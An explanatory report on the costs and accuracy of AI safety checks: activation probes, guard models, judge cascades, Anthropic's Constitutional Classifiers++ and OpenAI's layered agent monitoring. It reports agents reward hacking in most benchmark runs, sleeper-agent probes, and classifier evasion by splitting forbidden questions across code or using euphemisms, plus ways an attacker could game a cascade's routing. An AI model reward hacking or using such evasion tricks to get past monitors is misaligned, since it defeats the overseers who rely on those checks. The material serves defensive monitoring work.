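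These experiments covered only prompts, and the attackers had been trying to beat other defences. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse against attackers who target them directly, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B with examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and posts about mental health. The probes' average AUC was above 0.91, comparable to that of separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%.

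Neither rate is good enough for a check that blocks users on its own. Probes and language models tended to make different mistakes, so McKenzie and colleagues combined them. The probe scored every conversation, a language model read those scored closest to the median, and the system averaged the two scores. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B read 40% of the conversations, the pair did as well as the same model reading all of them. In general, pairing gave equal performance at a third to half the cost, though it didn't improve on the strongest model, Llama-3.3-70B.

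The saving might differ in live use. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, so those near the median score were the doubtful ones. In ordinary traffic almost all conversations are harmless, including those near the median, so a company would need a different rule for deciding which to pass on.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that single words could mislead the probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not when they removed the word "emergency". It could also miss prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

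### What long inputs did to Google's probes

Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing probe designs failed on very long prompts. The researchers tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts of up to about a million tokens that were mostly computer code. Some prompts contained a request for an attack before, after or in the middle of the code. A separate test used short attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories.

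| Check | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Windowed attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

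The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack because averaging over the code diluted the signal from the request. The attention probe had a similar problem because its weights were spread over so many tokens. The moving average solved this but raised many false alarms, because among a million tokens some harmless passage is likely to score high. It also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

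The probe design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Although trained only on short prompts, it handled long ones well. They also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs with a language model, to try about 2,500 designs, and the best of these did about as well.

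Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations take up far more space than the text. At two bytes per number, one layer of Llama-3.3-70B's activations for a million tokens fills about 16 gigabytes, while the text fills about 4 megabytes.

The windowed probe scored 2.64% on an error measure that gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% but cost more than 10,000 times as much. The error bars were wide, so the difference may be smaller or larger. The probe was more clearly weaker on disguised attacks, missing twice as many as Flash did.

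The windowed probe also flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding requests, or 7,000 in a million. At the review time and wage assumed earlier, checking those flags by hand would cost about $11,700, which is more than the cost of answering the million requests in the worked example. A company would therefore want another automatic check between the probe and its reviewers.

### Detecting agents that cheat

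Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to agents that cheat to get a good score. Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting AI models, tested three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. This count is broad, as it includes models copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem themselves.

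To find a signal for cheating, Goodfire took two groups of simple synthetic code examples and subtracted one group's average activation vector from the other's. The difference gives a direction that can serve as a probe's weights. Goodfire then searched internet text for passages that scored highest along this direction. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-conversion system that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, which suggests the direction represents cheating more generally.

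According to Goodfire, the probes caught cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed. A company could use them to pause a run while the model is cheating, or to find faulty tests that reward cheating. False alarms matter less in these benchmarks than in ordinary traffic because cheating is so common. If half of all runs involved cheating, and a probe caught 80% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 94% of its flags would be correct.

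### Probes for wrong and invented answers

An invented date looks just like a real one, so a check that reads only the text may be unable to tell them apart. The model's activations sometimes differ, however. Tillman and Mossing tested for this difference at OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025), using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because GPT-4o found them hard. They had the model answer each question five times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They trained probes on about 8,000 of the answers and tested them on about 2,000 others.

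With enough training examples, the probes were much better at identifying wrong answers than GPT-4o was when asked directly. The test may have been unfair to GPT-4o, which had to say yes or no without reasoning first. The result is still encouraging because the probed model had got these questions wrong five times out of five, so some of the errors may have been ones that repeated sampling can't detect.

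*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains probes to predict the semantic entropy of a model's answers from its activations for a single answer. The training labels come from repeated sampling instead of an answer key. In the worked example, generating ten answers to each of 10,000 training questions would cost about $780, plus the cost of comparing them. Sampling ten answers at runtime would add nine per request, an overhead of 643%. By avoiding that overhead, the probe would recover the $780 after about 12,000 requests.

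A probe of this kind also misses errors that the model repeats every time, because semantic entropy misses them. A probe trained on correctness, like those of Tillman and Mossing, might catch them.

Goodfire used hallucination probes both to reward Google's Gemma-3-12B during training and to check its outputs at runtime. The two uses together reduced the model's hallucinations by 58%, and each intervention cost about 90 times less than it would have with a judge model. The 58% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the runtime check.

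### Are probes nearly free?

A probe uses about a million times fewer operations than a guard model, but the difference in delay is much smaller. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) measured both on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained probes that combine information from all of the model's layers and compared them with guard models that screen the prompt first.

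| Setup | Time per request | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 26 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Simplest probe | 30 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Most accurate probe | 40 ms | 7.0 GB |
| Separate guard models | 88 to 123 ms | 8.0 to 22.8 GB |

The most accurate probe added 14 milliseconds, or 52%. That percentage is high mainly because the model generated only one token per request. These probes check the prompt, so the same 14 milliseconds would be a tiny part of the time needed to generate a long reply.

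The extra time improved accuracy. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labelled for toxicity, the simplest probe had an F1 score of 73.5 and the most accurate had 84.5. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.) A separate 780-million-parameter classifier scored 82.2.

Some probes also require the model to process extra text. Tillman and Mossing got better results from small training sets when they added a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and probed the activations at the end of the question. But they also converted the conversation to plain text, so the model had to process all of it again. In the worked example, reprocessing 1,500 tokens at $3 per million would add 43% to the cost of the request. Cunningham and colleagues added only about 3% because they appended the question to the original prompt, which avoided the reprocessing.

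Labelled data is another expense, though the amount needed varies widely. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes significantly by adding 32 examples from the setting where the probes would be used. Anthropic used even less data in an experiment on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger. It built a probe from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The probe predicted misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99, although misbehaviour that is deliberately trained may produce a clearer signal than misbehaviour that develops by itself.

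A large dataset helps less if it differs from live traffic. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained their most accurate probe on another safety dataset of about 89,000 examples, its F1 score on ToxicChat fell from 84.5 to 72.9. The simplest probe's score fell from 73.5 to 53.3.

A probe's weights also apply to only one layer of one model. When a company releases a new model, it has to run the labelled examples through that model, retrain the probe and choose a new threshold. The training itself is cheap. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on one chip once they had saved the activations. They spent about $7,000 on computing for the whole project, including failed experiments and the language models they used for comparison.

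For a large provider, $7,000 per model is trivial. For a small company that runs its own model, the guard model in the worked example might be the better choice. It costs about $0.00014 per request, so $7,000 would pay for around 50 million checks. A probe saves far more when the alternative is an expensive judge or the company has heavy traffic.

### Who can use a probe

Only whoever runs a model can read its activations. A customer that sends requests to a closed model through the provider's API gets back text, sometimes with token probabilities. The provider can run probes on the customer's behalf, but the provider decides what they detect. A law firm worried about invented citations could train its own probe for them on an open-weight model that it runs itself, but not on a closed model.

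A customer could also feed the conversation through an open-weight model and probe that model's activations instead. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) shows what is lost by doing this. The paper first tests a probe the usual way, on replies from the model it was built for, Qwen2.5-32B. The probe's AUC was 0.97, while a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.996 and used about 750,000 times as many operations. On complete replies, with thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms, the probe flagged 12% of harmless replies and the guard 6%, though the thresholds were based on only 51 harmless replies.

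The probe was then tested on conversations from two smaller models by running the text through Qwen2.5-32B. Its AUC fell to 0.96 on one and 0.89 on the other, below the guard's 0.98 and 0.92. The probe also lost its compute advantage, because at two operations per parameter per token, a pass through the 32-billion-parameter model takes about eight times as many operations as a pass through the guard. For the smaller of the two models, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the check would use about 20 times as many operations per token as the model itself.

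A smaller model can make this approach affordable. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small text encoder, a model that turns an agent's transcript into a single vector, and put a linear probe on top of it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 83% of reward hacking, compared with 71% for a judge model given the same information, and cost about one ten-thousandth as much per transcript. The two had almost the same AUC (0.947 and 0.951). The encoder needs labelled transcripts for training, but it doesn't use the agent's activations, so a customer of a closed model could run it on any transcript the provider lets them see.

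## Cascades that reserve the expensive checks for suspicious cases

A probe is cheap enough to run on every request, but it raises too many false alarms to block users by itself. A judge model is usually more accurate, but running it on every request can add tens of percent to the inference bill. A cascade runs the cheap check on all traffic and the expensive one only on the cases the first flags. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, which rejected most candidates with a quick test and spent more computation on the doubtful ones.

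### The cost of a cascade

With three stages, the average overhead is

C = c₁ + e₁c₂ + e₁e₂c₃.

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs per case of the three stages, as a share of the cost of the work being checked. The escalation rate e₁ is the share of cases that the first stage passes to the second, and e₂ is the share of cases reaching the second stage that it passes to the third. Every case goes through the first stage, so c₁ has to be small, but a later stage can be very expensive if few cases reach it.

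Suppose a probe costs 0.1% of an exchange (a prompt and its reply) and flags 2% of exchanges. A judge model that costs 30% of an exchange reads the flagged ones, plus a random 5% of the rest. It therefore reads 2% + 5% × 98% = 6.9% of the traffic, and the total overhead is

0.1% + 6.9% × 30% ≈ 2.2%.

Having the judge read everything would cost 30%, about 14 times as much.

The cascade also catches fewer bad exchanges than the judge alone, because the judge usually doesn't read the ones the probe passes as harmless. If the probe catches 90% of bad exchanges and the judge catches 80% of those it reads, the cascade catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, compared with 80% for the judge alone. The table also includes a version in which the probe has a looser threshold, flags 10% of the traffic and (by assumption) catches 97% of bad exchanges.

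| Arrangement | Overhead | Bad exchanges caught |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags 2%, judge reads those | 0.7% | 72% |
| The same, plus a random 5% of the rest | 2.2% | 72.4% |
| Probe flags 10%, judge reads those | 3.1% | 77.6% |
| Judge reads everything | 30% | 80% |

Judging the most suspicious 2% of exchanges adds 0.6 percentage points of overhead and catches 72 of every 100 bad exchanges. Extending the judge to the other 98% would catch 8 more and add another 29.4 points.

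*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go rogue, measured a two-stage cascade. Fixed text patterns check each step of an agent's run and pass uncertain steps, those with a confidence score between 0.40 and 0.80, to a judge. The patterns settled 74.2% of steps, leaving 25.8% for the judge. *StepShield* counts the patterns as free and prices the judge at $0.0003 per step, so checking a million steps costs about $77, compared with $300 if the judge checked them all. Because steps outside the confidence range never reach the judge, nothing corrects the patterns' confident mistakes.

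Computer security teams use cascades with much lower escalation rates. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a two-day test run in which simple detectors screened 422,509 events a day and produced 4,732 signals. The system merged these into 85 alerts for a language model and sent 21 rare, severe signals down a separate fast path. With Gemini 4 as the model, a day's calls cost $0.76, while the detectors cost $0.0001. At the same price per call, having Gemini 4 read every event would have cost about $3,800 a day. Human analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false.

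These savings last only while the escalation rate stays low. If an organised attack or a change in what users ask about led the probe in the first example to flag half of all exchanges, the overhead would rise from 2.2% to about 16%. Unless the company had spare chips, some flagged exchanges would have to wait or go unchecked.

### When the first stage misses a new kind of attack

A first stage that works on familiar attacks may fail on new ones. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this on website requests, using Jev, a cheap decision model that returns probabilities instead of text, to decide which requests to flag as attacks. The test included path traversal, an attack that requests files outside the folders a website is meant to share. The first-stage models' training data contained no examples of it.

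Jev alone flagged 99% of the traversal attacks. In the cascades, a cheaper model screened the traffic first and forwarded only the most suspicious 20% to Jev. The cascade flagged 79% of the attacks when the first stage was ModernBERT, a small text classifier, and 19% when it was a simpler model based on short sequences of text. Both cascades were set to flag about 5% of harmless traffic overall.

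Hand-written rules, which needed no attack data for training, did better as a first stage. That cascade flagged 97% of traversal attacks and at least 89% of every attack family left out of training. But it flagged only 73% of recent exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It also flagged only 29% of authentication bypasses, in which the attacker gets in without logging in properly. The rules gave 80% of these bypasses a suspicion score of zero, the same score as most harmless traffic.

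Running Jev on every request would cost a service with ten million requests a day about $93,000 a year. Running it on only a fifth of them would save roughly $74,000, not counting the cost of the first stage. A large service might reasonably decide that this saving isn't worth missing a quarter of recent exploits. The decision would be harder with Clef, which would cost $614,000 a year to run on every request, because the saving would be about $490,000.

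### Random samples of unflagged traffic

In the first example, the random sample uses about two thirds of the cascade's compute and catches hardly any bad exchanges. Loosening the probe's threshold is a much better way to catch more. The sample is useful because it lets the company estimate how many bad exchanges the probe misses, which it can't do from the flagged traffic.

Suppose that one exchange in a thousand is harmful. In a million exchanges, the probe catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and leaves 100 among the 980,000 it doesn't flag. A 5% sample of those contains about five harmful exchanges, and the judge finds four. The company can then estimate the number missed as

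4 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 100.

A count of four is too small to be reliable, since chance could produce it if the probe had missed anywhere from about 30 to 250 exchanges. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag 490 harmless exchanges in the sample, and people would have to separate the four real cases from them. The company would need to combine samples over weeks to get a good estimate, though a common new attack that the probe misses completely would show up sooner.

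The calculation also depends on the judge's detection rate. If the company assumes a rate of 80% but the judge catches only 40% of the kind of exchange that the probe misses, the company's estimate of the number missed will be half the true number. The company therefore needs people to read some exchanges that neither check has flagged.

### Fewer false alarms, if the stages make different mistakes

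A cascade can reduce false alarms even more than it reduces compute. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the formula for two stages whose errors are independent:

odds after both flags = odds before × (d₁/f₁) × (d₂/f₂),

where d is a stage's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. In the example, the odds that an exchange is harmful start at 1 to 999. The probe's false-alarm rate is about 1.9%, since it flags 19,100 harmless exchanges in a million. If the judge's is 1%, the odds after both flags are almost 4 to 1, so about 79% of the final flags are correct.

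The judge alone would catch 800 harmful exchanges in a million and raise 9,990 false alarms. Excluding the random sample, the cascade catches 720 and raises 191 false alarms. At five minutes a flag and $20 an hour, the cost of human review falls from about $18,000 to $1,500. If an exchange costs about a cent, as in the earlier worked example, the cascade saves only about $3,100 in compute, so most of the savings come from people reading fewer flags.

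Most of this benefit disappears if the judge repeats the probe's mistakes. If it automatically agrees with the probe on a tenth of the harmless exchanges the probe flagged, false alarms rise from 191 to about 2,080. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently prompted copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second copy always agrees with the first, the cascade costs more than its first stage alone and is no more accurate.

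Shared mistakes have the opposite effect on detection. If the judge would have missed every exchange that the probe misses, the cascade loses no detections by withholding those exchanges from the judge, and it catches the full 80%. The 72% figure assumes that the judge would catch the same share of the exchanges the probe misses as of those it catches.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published the cost and robustness of a cascade at each stage of development. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the weapons classifiers that had added 23.7% to compute costs.

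The first change, checking the prompt and reply together, made the classifiers 50% more expensive to run. The old system checked the two separately, and attackers had found ways to make each look harmless by itself. Some scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a program and told Claude to reassemble it. Others had Claude refer to chemicals as "food flavorings" in its reply. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 that reads the reply together with the prompt while Claude is still writing.

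Anthropic then split the work between two exchange classifiers. The first was an internal model about a third the size and cost of the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the first classifier escalated exchanges rather than refusing them, Anthropic could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. At that threshold, it escalated about 10% of traffic. By the cascade formula, the two stages together cost 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that cost.

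The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of the reduction came from the newer model and better engineering, since using the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut compute by a factor of 3. The cascade cut it by a further factor of about 1.8.

The last change replaced the first classifier with a linear probe on Claude's own activations. The probe costs almost nothing and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the relative cost fell from 0.43 to 0.055. That is a factor of eight, the same reduction that Anthropic reports. For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores:

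final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic kept the probe's score because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two classifiers did together. On this data, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier could beat the Haiku classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. With 5.5% of live traffic escalated, the cascade uses closer to an eighteenth of the compute.

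Anthropic's comparison of the four systems gives compute as a percentage of the old system's, so the final version's 3.5% is not a share of Claude's inference. The third column of the table converts each figure to that share by multiplying it by 23.7%.

| System | Compute (old system = 100) | Approximate share of model inference | Serious vulnerabilities found | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
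| Old prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 0.8% is close to the "roughly 1%" that Anthropic gives for the final system "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The conversion is rough because the 23.7% came from an earlier version of the old system guarding a different model. Anthropic also tested the final system on traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper than Opus 4.0, so the percentage is probably higher for that model.

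A serious vulnerability in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The final system had the lowest rate, but the counts are too small to show that it is safer than the cascade before it. If both were equally weak, attackers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. Even at the old system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time.

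Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic reports that about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the system resists ordinary attackers, but weaker evidence that it resists the most skilled ones.

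In a month-long shadow deployment, which scored live traffic without blocking it, Anthropic found that the final system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or less than 1% of those the probe escalated. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the version of the old system in the table, and the two-classifier cascade refused even fewer queries.

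Designers of a cascade that checks a reply as the model writes it also have to decide how often to check. *Exstill* (2026), which proposes a chip for running language models, points out that checking in larger chunks either delays the reply or lets more of it reach the user unchecked.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's 2026 system monitors the company's own agents for misbehaviour. OpenAI expanded it after the Hugging Face hack and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. According to The Next Web, the system covers all inference with Astra, and all training runs and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, and that it won't pass the cost on to customers.

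OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated checks before a person responds:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes run on every token that the model generates.
- **Layer 1:** a language model reviews the agent's work.
- **Layer 2:** an agent investigates suspicious cases.
- **Layer 3:** a wider automated investigation looks beyond the original case.

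The later layers can be very expensive per case. An investigating agent may open files, compare several runs and follow up on what it finds, so its cost isn't limited by the length of one transcript. If an investigation costs 100 times as much as the run it examines, but only one run in 10,000 is investigated, the investigations add 1% to the total cost of the runs.

OpenAI tested three sizes of GPT-5.6 as the Layer 1 reviewer on recorded incidents. The smallest detected 20.4% of them, the middle one 63.4% and the largest 79.6%. OpenAI cautions that it had tuned the instructions for the largest model, so the smaller ones might do better with instructions tuned for them. Detection rates could also be lower on misbehaviour that is harder to notice, since recorded incidents have already been noticed.

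Even if better instructions closed half the gap, using a cheaper judge would make little sense in a cascade. In the first example, the judge reads the 2% of traffic that is flagged, plus a random sample. A judge that costs 30% as much as an exchange and detects 79.6% of the bad cases it reads adds 2.2% overhead, and together the probe and judge catch about 72% of bad cases. A judge that costs a tenth as much and detects 20.4% lowers the overhead to 0.3%, but the pair then catches only 18%. The company would save less than two points of overhead and lose 54 points of detection. If the judge had to read all the traffic, the cheaper one would save 27 points of overhead and be much more tempting to a company under pressure to cut costs.

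A stronger reviewer may also be harder to trust, because it could have the same faults as the agents it reviews. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues that combines weak but trusted models, strong but untrusted ones, and limited human review. A well-designed combination can do much better than any of the three alone.

### Why one company reports 1% and another 20%

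Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20% differ partly because their systems do different jobs. Both figures are shares of the inference being checked, so the gap doesn't come only from how they were calculated.

Anthropic's classifiers check only for help with certain weapons, and they need only the conversation to do so. Most conversations have nothing to do with these weapons, so a probe can clear about 94% of them. OpenAI's monitors check for any unauthorised action by an agent, such as strange file access, password theft or an attempt to avoid the monitor. The same command may be normal in one task and a serious breach in another, so a reviewer often needs the task, the agent's reasoning and the record of earlier steps.

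The two figures also cover different traffic. Anthropic's is for ordinary use of a released model, while OpenAI's is for internal training and evaluations, where the models are new and use tools, and researchers sometimes test dangerous abilities. A higher escalation rate would be reasonable for the internal work.

The cascade formula suggests how much the escalation rate matters. If Anthropic's system adds 1% and escalates 5.5% of traffic, its second stage costs about 18% of an exchange. Running that stage on all traffic would bring the overhead close to OpenAI's 20%. OpenAI's figure could come from a reviewer that costs a fifth as much as the agent and reads all its work, or from one that costs as much as the agent and reads a fifth of it.

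Companies guarding against the same threat can send different cases to the second check. According to *Exstill*, in OpenAI's biological safeguards for GPT-5's reasoning models, a fast classifier first identifies the topic, then a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the response. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get forbidden information. Innocent-looking biology questions are less likely to get past a topic filter, but the filter also escalates students' biology homework.

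Anthropic's 1% cost covers one group of dangers. A company that also wanted to detect fraud, cyberattacks and misbehaving agents could run more probes on the same activations at almost no extra cost, but each new probe would send more cases to the second stage. If ten such probes each escalated a different 5.5% of traffic, the second stage would process more than half of all traffic and cost about 10%.

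### Cascades that look for the right answer

A company can also use a cascade to answer questions more cheaply. A small model answers first, and the system passes doubtful cases to a larger one. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes a cascade as a series of models with a decision rule after each one. Based on the question and the answer, the rule either returns the answer to the user or sends the question to the next model. If the question reaches the last model, that model's answer is final.

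A safety cascade always adds to the cost of the reply, but a cascade in which a small model answers some questions and forwards the rest to a large one can reduce it. If the small model costs 10% as much as the large one and forwards 30% of questions, the total is 10% + 30% = 40% of the cost of using the large model for everything. At that price ratio, the cascade saves money if the small model forwards fewer than 90% of questions.

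This leaves out the cost of deciding which answers are doubtful. If the system compares three answers from the small model, the total rises to 60%. If it uses a judge as expensive as the large model, which adds the 57% overhead from the worked example, the total is 97% and the saving almost disappears. The cost of the decision rule therefore matters as much as the cost of the small model.

Researchers have tried several rules for choosing which model to use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites AutoMix, which uses confidence scores and learned routing to combine models, and HybridLLM, in which a small language model chooses between a small and a large model. Choosing before either model answers avoids running the small model on hard questions, but the choice can't take into account signs of trouble in the small model's answer.

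Suppose the small model keeps 70 of 100 questions and gets 66 right, and the large model gets 23 of the other 30 right. The cascade scores 89%. If the large model would have got 68 of the first 70 right, using it for every question would score 91%, so the cascade gives up two percentage points of accuracy for a 60% saving. It is most likely to lose accuracy on questions where the small model is confident but wrong.

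An attacker could exploit the decision rule with a prompt that makes the small model confident in a wrong answer, so that the question never reaches the large model. The attacker could also make every answer look doubtful, so that every question goes through both models, at 110% of the cost of using the large model alone.

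## Who pays for the checks

A cascade reduces the cost of checking but doesn't eliminate it. Providers pay for computing, either directly or through fees, and so do deployers, which build the model into a product or use it in their own work. End users, who work with the results, mostly face delays and refused requests. When a check misses something, the model can also harm people outside the transaction.

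### Checks the provider pays for

In August 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told the technology news site The Register that the company's new monitoring was an internal research cost that it would not pass on to customers. That is plausible in the short run, because monitoring a training run costs the same no matter how many requests customers send, so it gives OpenAI no direct reason to raise the price of a request.

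The promise may not cover all of the company's checks. The monitoring OpenAI announced also covers its Astra model, which has since gone on sale. If it includes customers' use of Astra, the cost will grow with sales. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards against misuse and misalignment in released models as well.

Some observers doubt that OpenAI can keep absorbing the cost. The Next Web notes that the company is preparing to go public, doesn't expect a profit before 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted. *OpenAI连安全投入都要砍，AI失控的风险会不会更高？*, from the Chinese technology column 数码风物志 (2026), cites reports that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026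 and $40 billion in 2027, and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. The column mentions talk of cuts to safety spending but gives no evidence of any.

Monitoring probably costs little compared with those losses. If the monitored inference cost $5 billion a year (an invented figure), the monitors would cost $1 billion, or about 2% of the cash OpenAI expected to use in 2026. Dropping them would hardly change the company's finances, though a company under pressure from shareholders may look for many savings of that size.

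Providers would find it harder to absorb the cost of checking all customer traffic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI barely broke even while GPT-5 was its main model, after paying for inference, salaries, marketing and other operations but before paying for research. For now, investors pay for any checks that revenue doesn't cover. Providers also differ in how much they can absorb. Bergen (2025) cites a report that, after computing costs, OpenAI kept a larger share of its revenue from paid accounts than Anthropic did, although Anthropic spent more efficiently on servers overall.

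Providers offer some checks for free. In 2022, OpenAI introduced a free moderation service for developers that sorts text into categories such as hate and violence. A service like this is cheap to offer, since the guard model in the worked example screens a million requests for about $140. The service also helps keep harmful requests away from the provider's own models. But the provider chooses the categories and can end the offer. In code review, for example, Google ended Gemini's free tier for individuals in June 2026, according to Codacy's *AI code review · billing model comparison* (2026).

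### Filters that deployers buy

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells ready-made filters called Guardrails. A content filter blocks harmful text, and a "denied topics" filter blocks subjects that the deployer lists. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, each filter costs $0.15 per 1,000 text units, where a unit is up to 1,000 characters. AWS gives the example of a support chatbot that answers 1,000 questions an hour. A 200-character question counts as one unit and a 1,500-character reply as two, so running both filters costs $0.90 an hour, or about $7,900 a year.

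The $0.0105 request in the worked example is six text units at four characters per token, four for the prompt and two for the reply. The table compares the filters with two guard models that AWS also rents out, with each assumed to write a 100-token verdict.

| Check | Price per request | Added to the request's cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | $0.00013 | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | $0.00029 | 2.7% |
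| One Guardrails filter | $0.0009 | 8.6% |
| Two Guardrails filters | $0.0018 | 17% |
| Two filters at prices before December 2024 | $0.0105 | 100% |

The two filters cost about 14 times as much as the smaller guard model. If that model read a 2,000-token policy and generated 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its price would rise to about $0.00047, about a quarter of what the filters cost. A deployer who pays more for the filters doesn't have to write detailed policies or design prompts for a guard model.

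These fees are a poor guide to the computing cost. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced cuts of 80% for content filters and 85% for denied topics. The earlier fees were probably far above the cost of computing, unless AWS was willing to lose money at the new prices to attract customers. Fees also vary by location. AWS's European price list, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, puts content filters at about €0.26 per 1,000 units, over 70% more than the American price even at one dollar to the euro.

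The filters can cost more than the answer when the model is cheap. AWS sells OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.22 per million input tokens and $1.32 per million output tokens, so the example request would cost $0.00088 on Luna. Adding both filters would triple that. A deployer that chose Luna to save money therefore has a strong reason to skip the filters or use a guard model instead.

Checks on important decisions can cost very little relative to the stakes. AWS describes a healthcare company that uses Automated Reasoning checks to compare treatment suggestions with medical guidelines. Checking 5,000 patient cases a month costs $6.80, or about a seventh of a cent per case.

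### Code review by the piece

Automated code review is much more expensive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduces a service that examines pull requests (proposed changes to a program) before programmers merge them. Anthropic bills by the token, and a review costs $15 to $25 on average. If an agent wrote the change for $5 of tokens, a $20 review would add 400% to the cost.

If ten programmers each propose 20 changes a month and each review costs $20, their company pays $4,000 a month to have every change reviewed once. Anthropic also lets customers have a change reviewed again whenever the programmer uploads a new version. With three versions of each change, the monthly bill could reach $12,000. Reviews are billed separately from the usage included in the customer's plan, so the company can see exactly what it pays for checks.

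Reviews can still be worth the money. If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour (another invented figure), a bug that takes eight hours to fix costs $800. Reviews would pay for themselves if they prevented one such bug in every 40 changes. Customers can also cap their monthly spending and choose which repositories get reviews, so a company's budget may determine how much of its code gets reviewed.

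Other vendors charge a flat fee. In *Anthropic Claude Code Review*, Sood advertises unlimited reviews from her company, CodeAnt AI, for $24 per user per month. The same ten programmers would pay $240 a month, about a seventeenth of Anthropic's price for one review per change. The two products may differ greatly in how closely they examine the code, and Anthropic says its service is more expensive than lighter tools because it aims for depth. Unlike a vendor that bills by the token, a vendor with a flat fee makes more money if it uses less compute per review.

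Vendors have been moving towards charging by usage. Codacy, which also sells code review, found that three of five vendors changed their billing model between April and June 2026. One of them, Bugbot, is replacing a $40 monthly fee per seat with usage pricing as customers renew. GitHub now charges credits for the tokens a Copilot review uses and separate fees for the machines that run it, according to Codacy's *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request*.

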